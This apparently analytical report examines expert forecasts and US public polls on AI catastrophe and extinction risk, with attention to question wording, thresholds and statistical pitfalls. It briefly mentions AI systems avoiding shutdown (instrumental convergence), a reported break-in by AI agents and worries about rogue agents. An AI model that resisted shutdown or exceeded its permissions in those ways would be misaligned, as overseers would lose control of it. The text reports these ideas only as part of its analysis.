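In the study, 18 of the 24 risks had an estimated chance of at least 10% of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The chance of at least one catastrophe could be anywhere from 21.5% to 100% under the published figures. It would be 21.5%, the largest single estimate, if the other catastrophes happened only alongside the most likely one. If the 18 risks were independent at exactly 10% each, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%.

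Some of the risks overlap, including dangerous capabilities and weapons, which have the two highest estimates. Competitive dynamics would mostly do harm by making other risks on the list more likely, since a race causes deaths only if it leads to an unsafe system. Even the minimum of 21.5% is strictly valid only if the same people rated every risk, but a different subset of the panel rated each one. The simplest remedy would have been to also ask every expert for the chance of at least one AI catastrophe by 2030.

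The figures are also much higher than those from forecasting tournaments, which Saeri and colleagues put at 0.01–0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but the tournaments used a far higher threshold for catastrophe. Selection may also widen the gap. Experts who volunteer for a study of AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues, and those in this study rated only risks in their own fields, where their concern may be highest. Nobody can say how much each factor contributes until the same group gives estimates for both thresholds.

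### Concern and rated severity

Panel members also each chose the three risks that concerned them most, this time from the whole list. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of members), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (both 21.6%). If members had chosen at random, 12.5% would have picked each risk, so the top risks were chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict.

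Two of these five concerns are about what people believe and whether they can still agree on facts, and neither ranked in the top five for severity. Competitive dynamics ranked near the top for severity but was not among the five leading concerns. The gap was even larger for overreliance on AI, which ranked far higher as a concern than for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may be especially salient, or that experts care about harms the severity scale does not capture well.

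The second explanation deserves at least as much attention. Losing a shared sense of what is true is hard to express in deaths or dollars, so an expert could reasonably worry about it more than a rating on that scale would show. The study's data are public and could help distinguish the two explanations. If salience is the cause, experts' concerns should match the severity ratings more closely for risks in their own field than for other risks. If the scale is the cause, the mismatch should appear both within their field and outside it.

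### Sources of disagreement among experts

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI specialists found two broad camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned specialists were the least familiar with such ideas. The survey's reading experiment barely changed participants' opinions.

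Field's finding doesn't show that people worried about AI are right, though they often take comfort in it. Learning about these ideas may cause concern, or concerned people may seek them out. Believers in astrology also know its vocabulary better than sceptics do, and that isn't evidence for astrology. The finding does weaken one argument for reassurance, because an expert's dismissal of a danger carries less weight if the expert has never encountered the main arguments that it is real.

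Many researchers suspect the opposite. In the AI Impacts survey, 55% of the 671 people asked said that concerns about future AI risks were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. Ignorance on one side or the other may well explain some disagreement in the wider profession, but it explains little of the gap in the adversarial collaboration, where both sides had studied the arguments for weeks.

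The two groups still differed in their starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. They also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. A reader of the report suggested that this trust might follow from their position rather than from taste, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to history.

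Some of the disagreement may have little to do with AI. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. They may have had good reasons to think civilisation is fragile, or they may have been more willing to assign large probabilities to disasters. In either case, learning more about AI would not fully resolve the disagreement.

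### What no panel can show about accuracy

Forecasters earn trust by being right, but no panel has a track record on AI catastrophes. Ordinary scoring helps little, as the tournament's results illustrate. Individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen. Similarly, a forecaster who always predicts no catastrophe will score well until one happens. The group median was much more accurate than the typical individual, but averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person, so a mistake that everyone shares remains.

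More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The answers will show who understands the pace of AI better, and possibly whether people who forecast well over eight years hold distinctive views on long-run risk.

They will not settle which estimate of extinction is better, and neither would humanity's survival to 2100. The chance of avoiding extinction by AI before then is 99.6% according to the superforecasters' median and 97% according to the AI experts' median. Survival is therefore only 1.03 times as likely on the superforecasters' estimate, so it would be very weak evidence in their favour.

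## Experts and the public answering the same questions

Claims about whether the public or experts worry more about AI often rest on two separate surveys, and the answer can depend on which two are compared. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans about extinction from AI by the same date and found a median of about 15%, five times the experts' figure. But the tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median was 2%.

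Even professional forecasters sometimes compare estimates of different outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Dario Amodei's 25% estimate, which it describes as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades, with experts' 2% estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2050. But Amodei did not mention extinction or give a date, and the experts were estimating the chance that a tenth of humanity would die.

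In a paired survey, experts and the public answer the same question in the same format at about the same time, so a gap between their estimates can't be due to differences in the outcome, deadline or condition they were asked about. The gap may still arise because the two groups interpret the wording differently, because the format affects one group more than the other, or because one or both samples don't represent their group well.

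### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project, in November 2025. LEAP repeatedly surveys about 1,400 members of the public, about 60 superforecasters and a group of experts about AI. Most of the public group were unusually engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, but weighting can't correct for whatever traits lead people to keep volunteering for surveys about the future.

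The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, before the break-in by OpenAI's agents and the September resignations. In one question, respondents estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The public's median estimate was the lowest at 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters.

In their written reasons, forecasters on the panel most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They cited transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. The public's median may have been lower because respondents did not think of events like a power grid failure, which could easily cause fifty deaths at some point in almost 25 years. The institute could test this by listing the panel's routes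 for half of the public sample. If that half's median rose towards the experts', the gap would have more to do with what came to mind than with disagreement about AI.

The panel also gave forecasts for a much larger catastrophe, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' figures in the table come from *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article.

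| Deadline | Experts, slow AI progress | Experts, no assumption about progress | Experts, rapid AI progress | Superforecasters, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 2.4% |

Superforecasters thought the smaller event was more likely than experts did, but gave the catastrophe less than half the probability that experts did. They seem to doubt that harm would grow from dozens of deaths to hundreds of millions, and some panellists argued that smaller disasters would prompt governments to act first. The public was less alarmed about the smaller event, but that finding can't be extended to the catastrophe because the Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't give the public's median for it.

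The institute says rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold, while the Greek article reports that assuming rapid progress roughly doubled the estimates. Both are about right, because the institute compares rapid progress with slow progress and the article compares it with the forecast that assumes neither. For risk by 2030, the ratio of rapid to slow is more than 12 to 1. For anyone who has become convinced since June that progress will be rapid, the experts' relevant estimate is 5% by 2050, not the 2% from the forecast that assumes neither.

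Even the low figures are not especially comforting. A 0.1% chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2030 amounts to about 800,000 expected deaths.

### AI's share of catastrophic risk

If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, of which AI accounts for 10 percentage points. When the institute calculated AI's share of the risk for each respondent, the median was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

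These figures imply that experts expect rapid AI progress to leave the risk from other causes about the same. With slow progress, the 2% risk from AI is 30% of the total, so the total is nearly 7% and other causes contribute a little under 5 percentage points. With rapid progress, they contribute 5. This arithmetic is rough because the medians come from different people, but it suggests that hardly anyone on the panel expected AI to prevent pandemics or wars.

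AI's share also depends on how a forecaster classifies mixed cases. Panellists who gave AI a high share thought it was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, so that a disaster without AI was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a low share treated the other routes as substantial risks in their own right. Two forecasters could agree on the chance of a nuclear war in which AI played some part and still disagree about whether to count it in AI's share.

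Rapid AI progress raises some threats more than others. Experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $70 billion under rapid progress, about 52% more than the $46 billion they expected under slow progress. They also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 under rapid progress.

Opinions vary widely around all these medians. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. The eight-point difference between experts and superforecasters on the smaller event is therefore modest, but the gap of 27 points or more between each group and the public is harder to dismiss.

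### The panel beside the Delphi study

The Delphi study of 272 experts came out while LEAP's Wave 9 was collecting responses. The Delphi panel put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities alone would cause a catastrophe with a million deaths by 2030 at 21.5%. Wave 9's experts gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by the same year, but their threshold was more than 800 million deaths. LEAP also asked about a smaller event, which allows a fairer comparison after some arithmetic.

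According to the institute's summary, experts and superforecasters think that if such an event occurs, there is a 50% chance it will happen by 2035. The summary also gives a 25% chance by 2031 without repeating the condition, which almost certainly still applies. Experts put the overall chance of such an event at 62%, so their overall chance by 2035 is half that, or 31%. If the 25% were also an overall chance, they would be expecting 25 percentage points of risk in the first five years and only six in the following four, even though the technology is becoming more capable.

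With the condition applied, the chance by 2031 is

0.25 × 62% = 15.5% for experts, and 0.25 × 70% = 17.5% for superforecasters.

Multiplying medians is only approximate, but 15% is a much better summary of the experts' view than 25%.

| | LEAP experts | Delphi experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Any AI cause | Dangerous capabilities only |
| Deadline | 2031 | 2030 |
| Deaths | At least 50 | More than one million |
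| Financial loss | $100 billion | More than $100 billion |
| Intangible harm | Not counted | Counted |
| Condition | None | No new AI-specific safeguards |
| Average used | Median | Mean |
| Estimate | About 15% | 21.5% |

The LEAP question allows any cause, a later deadline and far fewer deaths. Except for the intangible harms, the same people answering both questions on the same terms would therefore have to give it the higher figure. Its figure is lower, so other differences must matter.

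Intangible harms are the clearest candidate for something that would count in the Delphi study but not in LEAP's question about a harm event. An expert who expects AI to seriously damage democracy but kill nobody would include that damage only in the Delphi study. LEAP has a separate question about authoritarianism, which makes its answers easier to interpret. Smaller losses that add up over several years could also count only in the Delphi study.

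The estimates also depend on assumptions about safeguards. Assuming cost-effective safeguards, the Delphi estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, below LEAP's 15%. LEAP's experts did not assume any particular level of safeguards, but presumably allowed for some.

Using means rather than medians can account for at least as much of the difference. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, which announced the Delphi results, gives means, and a few high answers can pull a mean well above the typical answer. If ten experts answer 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70%, their mean is 21.5% but their median is 10%. In the large survey of AI researchers, the mean estimate for extinction was more than three times the median. The Delphi data are public, so anyone could calculate the medians and remove this difference.

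The response format may also have raised the Delphi figure, because someone with no idea how to divide 100 points among the five levels of harm might put 20 on each. An answer near 20% for catastrophe is therefore hard to distinguish from the answer of someone with no opinion. However, the experts did not simply spread their points evenly, since their average severity was above the midpoint.

The panels also had different kinds of members. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes the Delphi experts as specialists in assessing AI risk, whereas LEAP recruited technical and non-technical experts on AI in general. The specialists may have been more worried to begin with.

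Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the Delphi study, called its results "incredibly worrisome" and said that risks of 10% would be intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. Regulators in those industries base their figures on engineering models and operating records, whereas the 10% is a mean of opinions, so the comparison gives it more authority than it deserves. His conclusion would still hold at a much lower figure, though, because no aviation regulator would accept LEAP's 0.3% chance of 800 million deaths either.

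### When odds replace percentages

The tournament's survey of college graduates shows the limits of asking experts and the public the same questions. Bridget Williams, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the sample as largely from the United Kingdom and the United States. The graduates first answered in percentages, as the tournament's participants did. In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X".

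| Extinction by 2100 | Experts, percentages | Superforecasters, percentages | Graduates, percentages | Graduates, odds with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 6% | 1% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The graduates' median estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000 when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. They look much more worried than superforecasters and nearly as worried as experts when they answer in percentages, but far less worried than either group when they answer in odds.

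Neither figure seems to be what the graduates really believed. If 5% had been a settled view, ten examples about coins and lightning should not have changed it. Their second answer makes human extinction less likely than a given baby becoming president. Mammal species typically last something like a million years, which suggests a risk of roughly 1 in 13,000 from natural causes alone over the same period, about a thousand times the graduates' second answer.

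More plausibly, many of them believed only that extinction was possible but very unlikely, and relied on the question to choose a number. 1% or 5% feels small on a percentage scale, but after a list of examples that reaches 1 in 10 million, a small chance means millions to one. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which had more effect. Separating the effects would take two more versions, one giving the rare examples as percentages and the other asking for odds after common examples, such as a die landing on five.

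The median for AI stayed roughly the same fraction of the median for all causes, at 40% in the first version and 50% in the second. The graduates had no stable sense of how probable extinction was, but they may have had a fairly stable sense of how much of the danger came from AI. If that holds in other surveys, surveys of the public will be more useful for comparing threats than for estimating how probable any one of them is.

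The effect is much less of a problem for LEAP's smaller event. An answer of 35% means "less likely than not, but quite possible" in any format, and examples of lightning strikes seem very unlikely to lower it to one in a million.

### Whether experts are as easily moved

The organisers did not give the odds version to the tournament's experts or superforecasters, so nobody knows how far their answers would have fallen. A smaller drop is plausible because most of the experts had already formed views on the subject and superforecasters routinely work with small probabilities. LEAP's experts were also willing to go below 1%, giving a median of 0.08% for one forecast.

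Even if the format lowered AI experts' estimate by a factor of only 750, compared with 750,000 for the graduates, their 3% would become 1 in 25,000. Wording has also affected experts' answers to other questions, such as when AI researchers expect full automation. The institute's briefing material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, which could have drawn forecasters towards that number. It can't have determined their answers, since the superforecasters ended up at 0.38%.

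This experiment is probably the best evidence for the argument in AI as Normal Technology that estimates of existential risk may be nothing more than guesses. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote that essay, advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable, because he objects only to forecasts of existential risk, not to forecasting in general. But the experiment doesn't justify preferring the lower figure, since the 1 in 30 million came from the same sample as the 2%.

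### The dispute over the panel's scenarios

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario assumed substantial progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. No option described AI stalling, which could have led panellists to treat fast progress as normal.

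A co-author of the report replied that panellists were choosing the scenario that best matched their expectations, so "slow" included anything slower. Some panellists had complained that the slow scenario had already happened. The missing option was still a design flaw, because respondents who expected a stall had no way to say so. Progress since then has matched the panel's view better than its critic's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while experts did better but were still too slow. Todd's finding may also help explain the public's 35%, since people who expect weaker AI should expect less harm from it.

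The critic's other objection led to a correction. The institute had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. But the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, so experts were forecasting a vote. One expert might answer 23% because they see a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone votes "rapid". Another might give the same answer while being certain that progress will be moderate, because they expect 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid anyway.

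The institute wanted to reward accurate answers, so it needed a question it could eventually score. "Rapid progress" has no official definition, so a vote provides the result. The author who replied defended reading the answers as probabilities, but by early December 2025 the institute had reworded both the report and its announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

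The correction doesn't affect the Wave 9 estimates for slow and rapid progress, because respondents made them by assuming a scenario, not by predicting a vote. It does affect how the estimates can be combined. Weighting rapid progress at 23% and slow progress at 28% would treat a forecast of colleagues' opinions as a forecast of AI progress.

### Which harms divide the groups

LEAP's questions are mostly about probabilities, whereas a paired survey that the Pew Research Center published in April 2025 dealt mostly with attitudes. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts, whom it found through AI conferences. The public was more worried than the experts in this survey, with 51% more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the experts.

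The gap was much wider for some harms than for others:

| Share "extremely" or "very" concerned about | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |

The groups were far apart on jobs and human connection, but close together on bias and false information. The public worried more than experts about AI overall, but not about half the harms in the table. These results don't conflict with LEAP's, because someone can worry a great deal about losing a job to AI and still doubt that an AI system will ever kill 50 people at once.

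Pew found that 64% of the public thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts, so at least part of the gap in concern reflects a disagreement about what will happen. Experts may also worry less because they are less likely to lose their own jobs, in which case their lower concern would be a poor guide for everyone else.

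## What opinion polls about AI catastrophe measure

Four polls in 2026 asked Americans whether AI threatens humanity's survival. In June, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of voters considered extinction by AI likely. By mid-September, about 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Later that month, 73% were concerned about human survival, according to *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In October, 33% saw a high risk of extinction, according to *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH). The Quinnipiac dates and sample size in the table come from *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*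 (Al-Ahed News).

| Poll and dates (2026) | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
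| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | The risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high |

Each poll asked for a different kind of judgement, so opinion almost certainly did not fall from 73% to 33% in two weeks. Each kind of judgement supports different conclusions.

### Risk labels

Politico's 63% is the sum of three answers. The London firm Public First found that 17% of respondents called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Counting only the top two would have given 37% and supported the opposite headline, because the other 63% chose a lower answer or had no opinion.

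The choice of cut-off also changes how divided the parties look. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) stresses their agreement, and Trump and Harris voters were equally likely to choose the top answer (17%). But 43% of Harris voters and 34% of Trump voters rated the risk as significant or higher, and the gap was about ten points when moderate ratings were included.

News outlets then made the result sound stronger. Politico wrote that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day", a line that appears in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. That article's own headline presented a risk rating as fear, though someone who calls a risk moderate may not be afraid. By the end of the week, the headline of Landymore (2026) was *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

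People may also mean different probabilities by "moderate". One person might use it for a 1% chance of extinction, because 1% is a lot when everyone could die, and another for 30%. Two polls by Rethink Priorities (2023) show that verbal and numerical answers can match poorly. In April 2023, an estimated 66% of Americans called extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June, when the question asked for a percentage, half gave about 15% or more. The questions may have differed in other ways, such as the deadline, but few people would describe a 15% chance of extinction as "not at all likely".

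Labels are more useful for comparing threats that people rate on the same scale. In the October poll, the share of respondents who saw a high risk was 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for AI eliminating many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 54% for greater economic inequality, and 33% for extinction. Extinction would presumably have come first if respondents had been rating severity, so they were probably rating mostly likelihood. An official can reasonably conclude that Americans consider AI hacking much more likely than extinction, but can't turn the 33% into a probability.

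### Worry

Quinnipiac's 73% combines 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Worry depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A parent who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may be very concerned because it would kill their children. Someone who puts it at 20% may be less concerned because they expect it centuries from now, or think nobody can prevent it.

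In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how likely nine possible causes of human extinction were and how concerned they were about each. About as many people were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity (46%) as thought it at least somewhat likely (44%). For an act of God, concern was much lower than perceived likelihood (42% against 62%), possibly because some believers expect God to end the world and see no reason to worry about it.

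YouGov's results also show how readily people say they are "somewhat concerned". A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, and a tenth were at least that concerned about all nine causes. Only 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race before the poll named any cause, but 66% later said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. The second figure should not be higher, because anyone worried about nuclear extinction is worried about extinction. YouGov described this mismatch between general and specific concern as an example of the conjunction fallacy. Similarly, in March 2026, 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, fewer than had been concerned about AI alone three years earlier.

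Quinnipiac's wording makes it especially easy to express concern, because an AI system could "potentially threaten" human survival without harming anyone. YouGov's 2023 question was stricter, asking about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. Both figures are well below Quinnipiac's 73% for the whole country. The polls used different samples, but the wording probably accounts for much of the gap.

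The share who were "very concerned", 38%, is the more useful figure for a policymaker. It suggests that a large minority wants the government to take the danger seriously, and officials can respond to that without assuming these people expect to die.

Several poll results that autumn were 73% and are easy to confuse, but only Quinnipiac's is about human survival. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk of hacking. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, reported by The Straits Times, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 73% thought safe development was more important than staying ahead of other countries.

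### Misuse or loss of control

Quinnipiac also asked which of two threats concerned people more. Fifty-two percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it. Another 2% volunteered that AI would do no harm, and 12% gave no opinion. Misuse led even though the poll followed weeks of news about rogue agents.

The 33% is the share of respondents who chose autonomous AI as the greater concern. It leaves out people who were very worried about both threats but, having to choose one, chose the other. At least 40% of respondents were concerned about AI threatening human survival but did not choose autonomous agents. Some of them probably had misuse in mind when they answered the survival question, and others must have worried about both.

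A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted on 16–18 September, asked about the two threats separately. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own, and that even more worried about people using the models to harm others. Quinnipiac's poll found the same order, but its forced choice between the threats couldn't show that a majority worried about loss of control. Salvanto's television report on the CBS poll presented the worry as a prediction in its headline, *Most Americans think AI will harm humans, CBS News polling shows*.

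The CBS questions set no severity threshold, so a respondent who worries about people using AI for harm may be thinking of scam calls or of a pandemic. "People" is also a broad category. CBS News' *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms* highlights fears that other countries will use AI to harm people, and the remedies for a hostile state differ from those for a fraudster. The results suggest that a policy aimed only at runaway AI would miss the public's larger concern, but the 52-to-33 split between misuse and loss of control doesn't justify dividing spending in the same ratio.

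Pollsters could get clearer answers by defining each global risk before asking how likely it is, as GovAI's older *Topline questionnaire* did. It described large-scale cyberattacks, for example, as causing "large economic damages, tensions between countries, and widespread loss of trust in the internet". Similar definitions for AI misuse and loss of control, with a minimum number of deaths for each, would let people judge the two on equal terms.

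### Priority

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters considered extinction by AI likely, but only 6% named AI among the two issues that mattered most to them. A quarter of all voters considered extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

The two answers were only weakly connected. If 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% both thought so and left AI out of their top two issues, only about 2% thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Among the other 73% of voters, roughly 5% ranked AI in their top two, or about 4% of all voters. Rounding makes both shares uncertain, but voters who thought AI would probably end humanity seem to have been hardly any more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue.

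The claim in the poll's headline that these voters "don't care" is too strong. Each voter could name only two issues, and someone struggling with rent may put the cost of living first even if they also fear extinction. Voters may also expect extinction only in the distant future, or doubt that any politician can prevent it. Or they may not have fully meant "likely". Asking when they expected extinction, and whether they thought government could reduce the risk, would help separate these explanations.

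Jain argues that the danger remains theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He compares this to the US Supreme Court's reversal of *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that a reversal would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans once it happened. He also thinks it is too early to know the political implications of AI.

A candidate could infer from the 6% that few votes in June would depend on AI policy, but would be wrong to infer that voters oppose regulation. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed this.

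### Support for a pause

Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. When Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing to reduce risks and continuing for the sake of large benefits, 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down.

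The arguments in a question seem to matter less. In 2023 YouGov randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question quoted technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also included their critics' case. These polls are good evidence that most Americans want AI development to slow down, but much weaker evidence that most want it to stop, because many people choose a milder option when they have one.

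### AI beside other threats

In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,128 adult citizens on 14–16 August 2025, respondents chose up to three causes that they thought "most likely to cause human extinction" from a list:

| Cause | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% |
| Global warming or climate change | 34% |
| A pandemic | 26% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% |
| Robots or artificial intelligence | 16% |
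| Volcanoes, tsunamis and similar events | 15% |
| Religious apocalypse | 12% |
| Loss of the world's bees | 11% |
| Solar flare | 7% |
| Zombies | 3% |
| Aliens | 2% |

The question ranks threats but doesn't measure how likely people think each one is. Someone who gives nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic a 25% chance each and AI a 20% chance would leave AI out. Someone who gives AI a one in a million chance could include it, if they thought everything else was even less likely. Only 2% chose aliens in this question, although a quarter of Americans said they were worried about them on YouGov's 2023 concern scale.

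As in LEAP's forecasts, AI's share also depends on how people classify catastrophes that involve both AI and another threat. Someone who expects terrorists to design a virus with AI can reasonably tick "a pandemic" instead. The phrase "robots / artificial intelligence" may also make people think of films about killer machines, and listing zombies as another option probably reinforces that association.

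The limit of three choices can even reverse the apparent difference between parties. In this poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, but in the October 2026 poll, 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction from AI. Part of the reversal may be a real change, because liberals have become more worried since 2023, and the six-point gap could be due to chance. But 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Democrats fewer choices for AI.

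In Britain, fewer people named AI as a likely cause of human extinction when they weren't shown a list of threats. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimates that 9% of the public would name AI, while about 17% had chosen AI from YouGov's list in 2023. Climate change showed the opposite pattern, as 58% wrote it down but only 38% had chosen it from the list. Some people may never have thought of AI as a cause of extinction until they saw it listed. Others may have thought of it but left it out for fear of looking silly.

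An open-ended poll question shows which threats come to mind most readily, while a question that lists threats shows which ones people consider plausible once reminded of them. A government planning a public information campaign would learn more from the open-ended question, but neither type can show how much of its budget to spend on each threat.

General attitudes to AI are a poor substitute for either question. Perez and Dutta (2025), analysing the British Social Attitudes survey, found that people with right-wing views tended to see the benefits of AI applications more favourably. In the 2024 survey, however, supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI as a cause of extinction. Rethink Priorities treats that result cautiously because it has no immediate explanation. It suggests that many Reform voters may have had room to name a less obvious risk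 because they were much less likely to name climate change. Someone can welcome AI in hospitals and still think that it might end humanity. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys in several countries, found that many people hold positive and negative views of AI at once.

### Agreement, prompting and "50%"

Some people tend to agree with any statement put to them, a habit called acquiescence. In Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), from December 2025, 69% of 1,800 registered voters agreed that AI would "eliminate or reduce job opportunities" and 19% disagreed. This agree/disagree format should inflate agreement, but a Quinnipiac phone poll three months later found almost the same share, with 70% expecting AI to reduce job opportunities and 7% expecting it to increase them (Birnbaum, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, 2026).

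Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, may affect answers about extinction more than answers about other topics, because fewer people have thought about extinction. Pollsters could measure it by asking half the sample whether they agree that AI will probably end humanity and the other half whether they agree that it probably won't. If most people in each half agreed, policymakers could learn little from either result.

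Earlier questions in a poll can also prompt people to worry, but changing the wording and order doesn't always change the result. In its first 2023 poll, YouGov asked about extinction just after quoting a warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 46% were concerned. After criticism, YouGov moved the quotation to later in the poll, added eight other causes of extinction and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, and 46% were again concerned. Critics who call a question leading should ideally show that a neutral version gives a different answer.

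Another problem with asking for a percentage is that some people answer 50% to mean "I have no idea". If a fifth of a sample does this and everyone else's answers average 10%, the overall mean is 18%, almost double the average among people with an opinion. In its June 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities estimated a mean of 26%, although the most common answer was about 1%. High answers pulled the mean well above the median, and some of them may have been guesses of this kind. Pollsters can offer a "don't know" option or ask everyone who answers 50% whether they mean an even chance. Neither would remove the effect of asking for percentages rather than odds, which changed college graduates' estimates far more.

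"Moderate" may serve the same purpose on a scale of risk labels, since it sounds like a safe choice for someone with no opinion. It was the most common of the three answers that Politico counted. If many people chose it because they had no opinion, the 63% would be much less meaningful than the 37% who called the risk significant or almost certain.

### Who answers

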